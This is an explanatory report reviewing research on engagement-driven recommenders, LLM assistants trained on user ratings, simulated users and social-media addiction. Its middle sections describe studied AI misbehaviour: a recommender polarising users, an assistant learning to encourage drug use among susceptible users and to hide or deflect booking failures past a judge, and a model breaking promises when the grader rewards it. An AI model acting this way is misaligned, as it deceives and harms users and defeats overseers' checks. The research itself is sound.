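In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study a recommender that changes people's opinions because the change brings more engagement later. They call this user tampering. A recommended article may shift a reader's opinions, which affect what the reader clicks on next, and the recommender is rewarded for those clicks. The recommender has no direct record of the opinions. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos, and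 their records would be identical.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if its choices differ from those it would have learned if recommendations did not affect preferences. Influence is broader because it also includes changes that a feed causes by accident.

The simulated recommender shows a person 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers added one rule, loosely based on studies of polarisation on social media, that posts from the opposing side gradually make a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

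They trained the recommender to maximise clicks with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With left-wing users it learned a strategy in three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on.
3. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts to users who were now further to the left.

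It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whose opinions the recommender could not usefully shift, mostly got what they already liked.

A rough calculation shows how the second stage can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks, so eight of them lose 2.4. The recommender more than recovers these over the next fifteen left-wing posts if the chance of a click on each has risen by more than 2.4 / 15 = 0.16, from 40% to above 56%.

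Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation themselves, so the result doesn't show how easily real readers polarise. But they gave the algorithm no information that users had opinions or that those opinions could change, and the strategy also worked on types of user absent from training. The gain in clicks was small, and a crude alternative that recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source got about as many clicks. Repeated training runs still produced the polarising strategy.

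One possible remedy, a version of Carroll and colleagues' initial reward, is to score the recommender by the clicks that a model of the person's original preferences predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a system would keep withholding political articles from someone who had become interested in politics on their own.

### Training an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

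An assistant can affect a person in many more ways than a choice among three news sources allows. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds:

1. The assistant talks with simulated users, each of whom has a new opening message.
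2. A second language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 as that user would.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising, in four settings with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

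| Setting | The simulated user | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs, and likes approval | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Dislikes errors and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky acts | Is unsure whether to try something such as smoking, and enjoys it if they do | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it |
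| Politics | Asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the model's answers were almost entirely harmless, apart from some of the advice on risky acts. But its answers vary at random, and when a slightly more approving answer gets a slightly higher rating, the next round produces more like it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had about three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

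They call this "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering" because the assistant mostly exploits how people already rate answers, without changing the people in any lasting way. In the therapy-talk setting, for example, the simulated gambler already wants approval when the conversation starts. The advice setting comes closer to influence, because the assistant's answer affects whether the user tries smoking, and that experience then affects later ratings. All the main results come from conversations of one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and produced no significant extra harm. No simulated user came back the next day, so the experiments did not test habit or addiction.

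### Two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses. This is least believable in therapy conversations, where many people would value honest advice, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user. Notes supposedly kept from earlier sessions described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when it encouraged their harmful behaviour. The notes described the others as independent, and these users preferred being told to stop.

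Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, from a model trained with 10% susceptible users, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a little would help him get through his shifts. The assistant tells him to take it if the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggests exercise or meditation if they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress.

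The average rating does not show how differently susceptible users and other users rate the same qualities. In an invented example, susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honesty 3, while the others rate encouragement 2 and honesty 8.

| What the assistant does | Rating from the susceptible 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
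| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The highest average comes from treating the two groups differently. A developer who watched only the average would see it rise from 7.90 to 8.02 and might think the new version was slightly better.

The susceptible group's share of users made almost no difference to how harmfully the assistant treated its members. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an online post about the experiments, suggests that the number of susceptible users in the data matters more than their share, as long as the model can tell them apart from other users. In a service with 100 million users, 2% is two million people.

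The assistant can use almost any difference between users to tell which ones are susceptible. In a population split evenly between susceptible users and others, Williams and colleagues removed the descriptions of gullibility and gave susceptible users a liking for red and the others a liking for blue. The assistant learned to target the susceptible users faster than before, possibly because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone it has been told is gullible. In another version, the assistant had no notes on the users and their opening messages were identical, so it could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

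The training often barely changed the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Nothing in the test questions marks the person asking as susceptible, so the model answers as it would for the other 98% of users.

### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in public datasets of people's preferences between safer and less safe answers. Even when these data made up 75% of the training material, the harmful behaviour in therapy talk hardly decreased. The model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests did improve, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

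The second approach was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions tried worked best everywhere, and the approach failed in two ways.

The judge that filtered the training data identified most of the harmful answers in therapy talk and politics, but the assistant learned to produce them anyway. Among the answers that passed the filter, mildly approving ones still earned higher ratings than neutral ones, and the assistant learned from this pattern to give answers far worse than any that training had rewarded. According to the online post, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy-talk conversation by the end of training. It would have been more useful there if it had checked answers before users saw them, because it would have stopped most of the harmful ones.

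When the assistant helped with bookings, the judge caught its false claims of success, and it stopped making them. It learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge passed many of these answers, although its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

### Did the researchers write in the result?

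Williams and colleagues created the susceptible users and decided what those users would reward. In the overspending version of therapy talk, they told the rating model that such a user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". They also told the booking assistant that users will not know about an error unless it mentions one. A critic could say that the researchers only found what they had put there.

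They reply that their argument needs only a small minority of such users, and they give reasons to expect one. People like answers that support their views. They rate an answer before seeing its consequences, and they cannot see everything an assistant does. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose. The worry became less hypothetical in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and had been trained partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

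The reply is convincing about what the training would do with such users, and the 2% result strengthens it because the argument no longer has to assume that most people reward harm. It does not show how many susceptible users a real product would need. The simulated ones consistently reward encouragement and every conversation is rated, whereas real people rate few answers, often carelessly, so a small group's preferences could be much harder to pick up in training. The booking result depends least on unusual users, since no user can see a failed tool call, but a real traveller would find out when no ticket arrived.

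El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, avoid much of this objection because they did not write their simulated users to want anything harmful. They had two small language models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. An audience of 20 simulated people with varied biographies chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the messages the audience preferred.

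El and Zou then used another model to check for five kinds of problem, such as misrepresenting a product. The problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the rates were low. The largest relative rise, 188.6%, was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which increased from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

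El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions from before and after training. People picked the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the simulated customers' 55.9%, so the training also made the pitches more persuasive to real readers. Deception can explain very little of that preference, because misrepresentation in this model's pitches had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%. Their simulation has more believable users and much milder harm than the therapy experiments.

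### Learning the simulator, or the grader

Some of what a system learns from simulated users may not carry over to people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained assistants with a language model playing the user. Setting that model to give less varied replies made the assistant's reward rise faster and higher. But when a different language model played the user, the same assistant's performance improved at first and then declined as training continued. The assistant had adapted to quirks of the first simulator, which *LOGIGEN* calls "user-simulator hacking".

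*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if a simulated user goes along with an assistant's mistakes, training can produce an assistant that wins the simulator's approval without completing the task. The risk is realistic, since simulated users were more sycophantic than real ones in *PRISM-X* (2026). It also applies to the experiments by Williams and colleagues. In three of their four settings, a copy of the original Llama model rated the answers, so the assistant may have partly learned that model's preferences.

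In all these studies a system learns behaviour that happens to score well. It may also learn to work out what any grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same problem for people, whose behaviour fits several accounts of what they want. Researchers can test which account is right for a model by changing its beliefs, which they can't do with a person.

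Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

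They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise at nearly the same high rate before it had read any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. The 9% is more revealing because it shows how heavily the model's honesty depended on who was scoring it. In that condition, the leadership wanted the task finished, but the model kept its promise because it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

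The pattern extended to trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users, the leadership or European law. When two of those other authorities conflicted, its behaviour changed comparatively little over training. The trend was clear on average across 14 coding tests but weak or uncertain on some.

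The grader in these documents is an automatic program that scores code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest the same model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. If an assistant did become reward-seeking while training on simulated users, rewriting those users to reward honest advice might not be enough. The developer could see the assistant give honest advice in training, but it might still flatter real people if it expected them to reward flattery.

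## How simulated users compare with real people

Williams and colleagues showed what an assistant learns from simulated gamblers and travellers. It would learn the same things from real ones only if they behaved in the same way. Several research groups have tested how closely simulated users match real people by giving language models the same posts, tasks or histories as real people and comparing the responses.

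### Three months on a video app

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called OmniBehavior, built from Kuaishou's records. It contains 2.12 million interactions by 200 users between September and November 2025, covering videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and searches. In each of 6,000 test cases, a language model receives a user's profile, their earlier behaviour and a description of, say, a video. It predicts what the user did, such as whether they liked the video and how long they watched it.

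The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three human annotators scored 56.11 on a sample of the tasks, so careful people also often guess wrong about strangers. The model did best on watch time, where it scored 64.19 against the annotators' 68.83, but watch time does not show whether a viewer was satisfied or had meant to stop. On likes, shares and other yes-or-no responses to videos, the model scored 33.05 against their 50.21, on a measure that penalises both missed actions and false alarms.

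The models' mistakes followed a pattern:

- **Too active.** Real users took actions such as liking or buying less than 10% of the time. Models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40–60%.
- **Too alike.** The researchers divided how much each user's behaviour varied over time by how much users differed from one another. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7–0.87 for simulated ones. At 1, a person would resemble strangers as much as they resemble themselves.
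- **Too positive.** Real users often expressed strong negative emotions to customer service, while simulated users stayed neutral or cheerful.

The models made considerably better predictions when they had the person's own history. On yes-or-no actions, Qwen3-235B scored 0.26 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with that history and 0.12 with no history or someone else's. But for the 66 users with the longest records, extending the input beyond about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) brought no consistent improvement, so the models made little use of events from weeks earlier.

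OmniBehavior may also leave out some of the behaviour most relevant to addiction. To remove accidental touches and idle playback, Chen, Xu and colleagues discarded the longest 0.1% of viewings, which for videos meant anything over 879 seconds. Some of these viewings probably came from phones left playing, but others could have come from people who kept watching. The researchers also sorted users into clusters and kept the most typical member of each, which can preserve a group of heavy users but tends to drop the most extreme ones. At least one very heavy user remained, with a record of over 100,000 interactions, or more than 1,000 a day.

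### Customers and chatbot users

A cooperative simulated customer can make an AI agent look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

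GPT-4o's messages as a customer differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switched to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People tended to give little information at first and to complain when something went wrong. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number at once, and calmly tried something else if the agent failed. Zhou and colleagues combined six such comparisons, including task outcomes and ratings, into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

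Simulated ratings were also too high. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it scored the agent as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the length of the scale. It also overestimated how willing participants were to use the agent again. A developer who relied on those ratings would expect people to return to a service they had found unpleasant.

The success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, but participants thought 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check had succeeded. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% therefore shows that using simulated customers changes the test result, but it doesn't measure how often customers got what they wanted. The participants were also playing a role, and someone who had really lost a flight might be angrier, in which case the true gap would be wider.

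Most chatbot conversations have no assigned task. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses samples of 5,000 real conversations about coding and writing from WildChat, a public collection. The researchers extracted each user's goal and had 24 simulators pursue it with an assistant. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

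On their measure, zero means the two populations behave identically. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. In May 2026 the closest general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246 in coding and 0.466 in writing, and GPT-5.4 was slightly further off. In coding, Gemini failed to reproduce users who were terse, businesslike or commanding, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom expressed. Assigning conversations at random to Gemini or GPT-5.4 reduced the differences slightly, to 0.226 and 0.459. Many of the 24 simulators resembled one another, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it might seem.

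A simulator that resembles people in one setting may not in another. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, scored 0.247 in coding, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it played a customer in Zhou and colleagues' test, it scored 46.9, while GPT-4o scored 71.2.

### Persuasion and belief change

A simulated user can only show whether a feed or an assistant would influence people if it changes its mind when a person would. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that change their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and asked each of eight models to judge every reply as if it had written the post.

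They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of judgments on which the model and the poster agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Half of these replies had changed the poster's view, so chance agreement is 50%, however often the model predicts a change. In August 2026 kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, the newest model tested. GPT-5.5 therefore agreed with the posters on 58.9% of judgments, compared with 50% expected by chance.

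The test was difficult because the models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written. A human stranger might not have done much better. But the models agreed considerably more with one another than with the posters, which suggests that they share tendencies that people lack. For instance, posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

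The models also underestimated the effect of replies that relied on emotion alone. These persuaded 41.67% of real posters but only 24.34% of simulated ones. Only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to experience or authority persuaded more of the simulated posters (49.08%) than the real ones (42.86%).

A change in the instructions could make the same model accept too many replies or reject too many. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted a failed reply in 37.6% of its judgments and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0%. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, wrongful acceptances fell to 8.6% and wrongful rejections rose to 38.2%. A developer could therefore make a persuasive product look harmless through the wording of a prompt, even unintentionally.

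People also change their opinions after seeing what others think. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Each of 12 open models was given the age, personality scores and similar details of 341 participants, and played every participant for three rounds. In May 2026 the models changed their ratings more than people did, and 11 of the 12 moved more consistently towards the ratings they had seen. The correlation between the gap separating a participant's rating from the others' average and the change in that participant's rating was about 0.32 for people and 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B.

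The simulated participants' initial opinions often differed from those of the real people they represented. Across all the models, the highest correlation between a participant's first rating and the simulated version's was 0.31. More detailed descriptions of the participants might have helped, and the test did not include the largest commercial models. The two experiments suggest that a simulated trial of a feed could overstate the effect of seeing what others think and understate the effect of an emotional video. Both experiments tested immediate reactions, whereas a feed can repeat the same message for months.

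### Centaur

Researchers can simulate behaviour by prompting an assistant to play a person, or by training a model on records of what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the best-known example of the second approach, Centaur, in a 2024 paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2025. They described 160 psychology experiments in plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session.

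Centaur was better than the specialised psychological models at predicting the behaviour of people it had not seen, in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. On average, it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama before the training that produced Centaur (geometric means, calculated from the paper's scores). It also predicted people's responses better than Llama did on a familiar task with a new story, a gambling task with an extra option, and logic problems of a kind absent from Centaur's training.

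Psychologists use the two-step task to separate habitual from planned choices. They check whether people simply repeat what was last rewarded or take into account how the reward came about. When Centaur produced whole sessions of the task by itself, some runs looked habitual, some planned and some mixed, as with people. A simulator that reproduced this range could help to test which designs encourage people to act without planning.

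Critics object that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that mostly repeats the last choice predicts nearly every round correctly, because people switch only once or twice. When the model makes the choices itself, it hardly ever adapts to the swap. In the forty-video example at the start of this report, a model that always predicts "watches another" is likewise right 39 times out of 40, but it fails to predict when the person stops.

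Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in the task better than Llama, but when it played the task itself, it adapted less to the change and in some runs never switched. A simulated user like that would keep opening an app after it had stopped being fun and might look addicted, for reasons unrelated to addiction in people. Namazova and colleagues compared these runs with a standard learning model, not with human players. In a second task, they used human data and found that Centaur failed to explore more when it had more rounds left to benefit. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that task, so the two groups disagree about how well Centaur generates behaviour.

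Centaur also lacks some human limits. Bowers (2025) found that it sometimes repeated a list of 256 digits perfectly, and that it could respond accurately within a millisecond when asked to. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that Centaur contains no account of how people think and does not learn after training, except from its input. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), they argue that its 160 tasks amount to one task, reading the beginning of a story about an experiment and continuing it.

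A developer may not need a model that explains how people think if its predictions are good, and Binz and colleagues did not train Centaur to explain this. But good predictions alone are weak evidence that a model uses a human-like process. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the two-step task. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, without any training on the task.

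Such models also do more than copy patterns in past choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training, so they were using that information. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on familiar experiments, but on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 beat the best model without the training.

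### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

Short tasks can show how quickly people notice that a reward has fallen and how much they plan, and the habit-and-planning models of addiction need estimates of both. But each record in Centaur's data covers a single session, and the experimenter usually decides when it ends. No one in the data deletes an app, stays away for a week and comes back, and one session is too short to build up a stock of past use, which takes months. Chen, Xu and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar events through users' records on Kuaishou and found that over 60% depended on something from more than three days earlier.

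Experiments have shown why the usual simulated users are poor substitutes for people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 208,021 participants to compare base models, which continue text, with the assistants that companies make from them. In May 2026 the assistants predicted people less well in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but they grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. In a preliminary test on writing by Mehri and colleagues, a small base model also behaved more like real users than the assistant built from it.

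Better assistants therefore don't automatically make better simulated users. For simulating a particular person, a record of their past behaviour appears to be much more useful than a description of them in the prompt. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and diagnoses, predictions of individual behaviour hardly changed. By contrast, a record of the person's past behaviour more than doubled one model's score on Kuaishou.

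### Errors that hide addiction

For a study of addiction, the most damaging errors are those that hide the difference between a person who enjoys a product and one who cannot stop using it. Real people leave when they are bored, so if simulated users stay whatever they see, a developer cannot tell which feeds people would abandon if nothing compelled them to stay. Chen, Xu and colleagues warn that overactive simulations are poor at predicting when users will quit. Someone who keeps using a product while complaining angrily about it may want it without liking it, and a simulated user who is always polite never behaves this way.

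Relapse is harder to simulate because it takes time. A person has to try to stop, succeed for a while and then return. OmniBehavior covers three months, but it gives the model the user's real history before each prediction, so a simulated decision to delete an app on Monday would not carry over to Friday. AddictSim cannot represent relapse either, because its stock restarts with every session.

A simulation can leave out rare heavy users even when its average is right. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 people watch for 30 minutes a day and 20 watch for six hours. The average is 36.6 minutes, and a simulation in which everyone watches for that long would match it exactly but contain no heavy users. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained targeted a group that made up the same share of users, 2%. A company that tested it on 1,000 nearly identical simulated people would probably miss the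 targeting.

Some of these errors could make a product look less safe. Overactive simulated users exaggerate how much people will use it, so their viewing logs could be mistaken for signs of addiction. But heavy use in such a simulation is weak evidence of compulsion unless the simulated users can also want to stop and be unable to.

Training on real conversations can correct some of the errors. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to write users' messages, came closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' writing test, at 0.411. Its training data, WildChat, overlaps with the test data, so the result may overstate how closely it matches real users. Instructions alone seem less promising. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

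Another approach is to train a simulator on written criticism of what was unconvincing in its performances, as Sun, Zhou and colleagues did in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). In May 2026 their 8-billion-parameter model, DITTO, beat GPT-5.4 on six of ten tests of simulating people, including both tests of imitating chatbot users. The tests cover skills such as tracking what others believe, playing a character from a novel and making a pupil's mistakes in mathematics, but none follows a user from one day to the next.

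## Experiments and surveys on social media use

An experiment that runs for months can show habits forming or fading. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song followed about 2,000 American adults with Android phones from spring to summer 2020. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined.

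Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" as economists do, to mean habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app more now leads to more use later, and a self-control problem means that people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance. This definition is broader than the clinical one because it doesn't require harm or failed attempts to stop. A usage log doesn't show how much use comes from habit, self-control problems or enjoyment, so the researchers ran one randomised test for habit formation and another for self-control problems.

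### Paying people to cut down

Allcott and colleagues offered a random quarter of the participants about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and announced the offer three weeks before it took effect.

| Three-week period | Daily use compared with people who had no offer |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payment | 5 minutes less |
| During the payment | 56 minutes less (39%) |
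| Just after the payment ended | 19 minutes less |
| The following three weeks | 12 minutes less |

The people who had been paid to stay off the apps still used them less than the other group after the payment ended, when neither group had any money to gain by staying off. This is evidence of habit formation. Differences in taste can produce a similar pattern in viewing logs, but they don't explain this result, because the offer went to people chosen at random.

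The payment experiment doesn't show why past use matters. People may have stopped reaching for the phone at certain cues, but they may also have lost touch with friends online or discovered that they enjoyed other things. Only the first of these changes involves habit in the psychological sense.

Announcing the offer early tested whether people plan ahead. A payment for staying off an app works like a price for using it, and Becker and Murphy's rational addict cuts down before an expected price rise. According to the researchers' model, people who took full account of habit would have used the apps 16 minutes less per day before the payment began. The actual reduction was about 2 minutes, or 12% of that. (This figure leaves out the first half of the waiting period, when use dipped for reasons that may have had nothing to do with planning.)

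Participants knew about the habit. When asked to predict their use after the payment ended, they expected a lasting reduction and got its size roughly right, but they hardly acted on this knowledge. A user model that assumes people plan consistently would have been wrong about them.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Allcott and colleagues also let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Some people could extend the limit at once, some had to wait for up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all.

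Nobody was paid to set a limit, but 89% set one tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

Such an offer would distinguish between Ann and Ben, the imaginary viewers with identical logs, because only Ben meant not to watch and so has a reason to set a limit. Demand for limits therefore reveals self-control problems, at least among people who know they have them. Participants seemed to know about most of theirs, since those with neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their future use by only about 4%. They still underestimated it even though the surveys had just reminded them of their past use.

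The limits probably worked better than an ordinary phone setting would, because the surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. About half of the time saved went to other phone apps.

### How the estimate reaches 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they measured, or 48 minutes a day. They start from the effect of the limits in the first three weeks, a reduction of 24.3 minutes a day. Using an app less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further.

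The payment results show how large this second effect should be. Let $\rho$ be the share of past use that still counts three weeks later, and $\lambda$ the extra use that each minute of remembered use produces. The reductions of 56, 19 and 12 minutes give

$$\rho = \frac{12}{19} - \frac{19}{56} \approx 0.3, \qquad \lambda = \frac{19}{\rho \times 56} \approx 1.1$$

With the paper's unrounded figures, $\rho$ is 0.299 and $\lambda$ is 1.15. One extra minute a day, kept up indefinitely, then adds $\lambda\rho/(1-\rho)$, or about 0.49 minutes, through habit. So the long-run effect of removing self-control problems is

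$$\frac{24.3}{1 - 0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day}$$

which is 31% of 153.

About half of the 48 minutes was measured directly. The rest comes from the model, and one of the model's predictions failed. If weaker habits reduce use further, the effect of the limits should have grown over time. The paper's equations imply that it would have reached about 41 minutes a day in the last three weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments.

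The 31% estimate may also be too low. It assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but many people extended theirs. The estimate was larger under most of the other assumptions the researchers tried, and when they adjusted the sample to resemble the US population.

Participants also varied widely around the average. The model attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 26% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The payment and the limits improved people's answers about addiction and well-being two to three times as much among those who had initially reported more signs of addiction, or more interest in cutting down. How much people had used the apps beforehand made little difference, so a few survey questions were better than the usage log at predicting who would benefit.

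### What a feed chooses and what its readers want

The payment and the limits changed how long people spent on apps, but not what the apps showed them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied that content in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet they said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

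Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. If time spent showed what people want, users should have clearly preferred the tweets the engagement ranking chose.

| Engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Readers want to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
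| Readers want to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking to those in the chronological feed. The clear exception was politics, where the ranking chose angrier tweets that readers wanted less than the chronological ones.

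Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore reduce anger and partisanship in a feed without reducing this hostility. The result might differ on a platform, which would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

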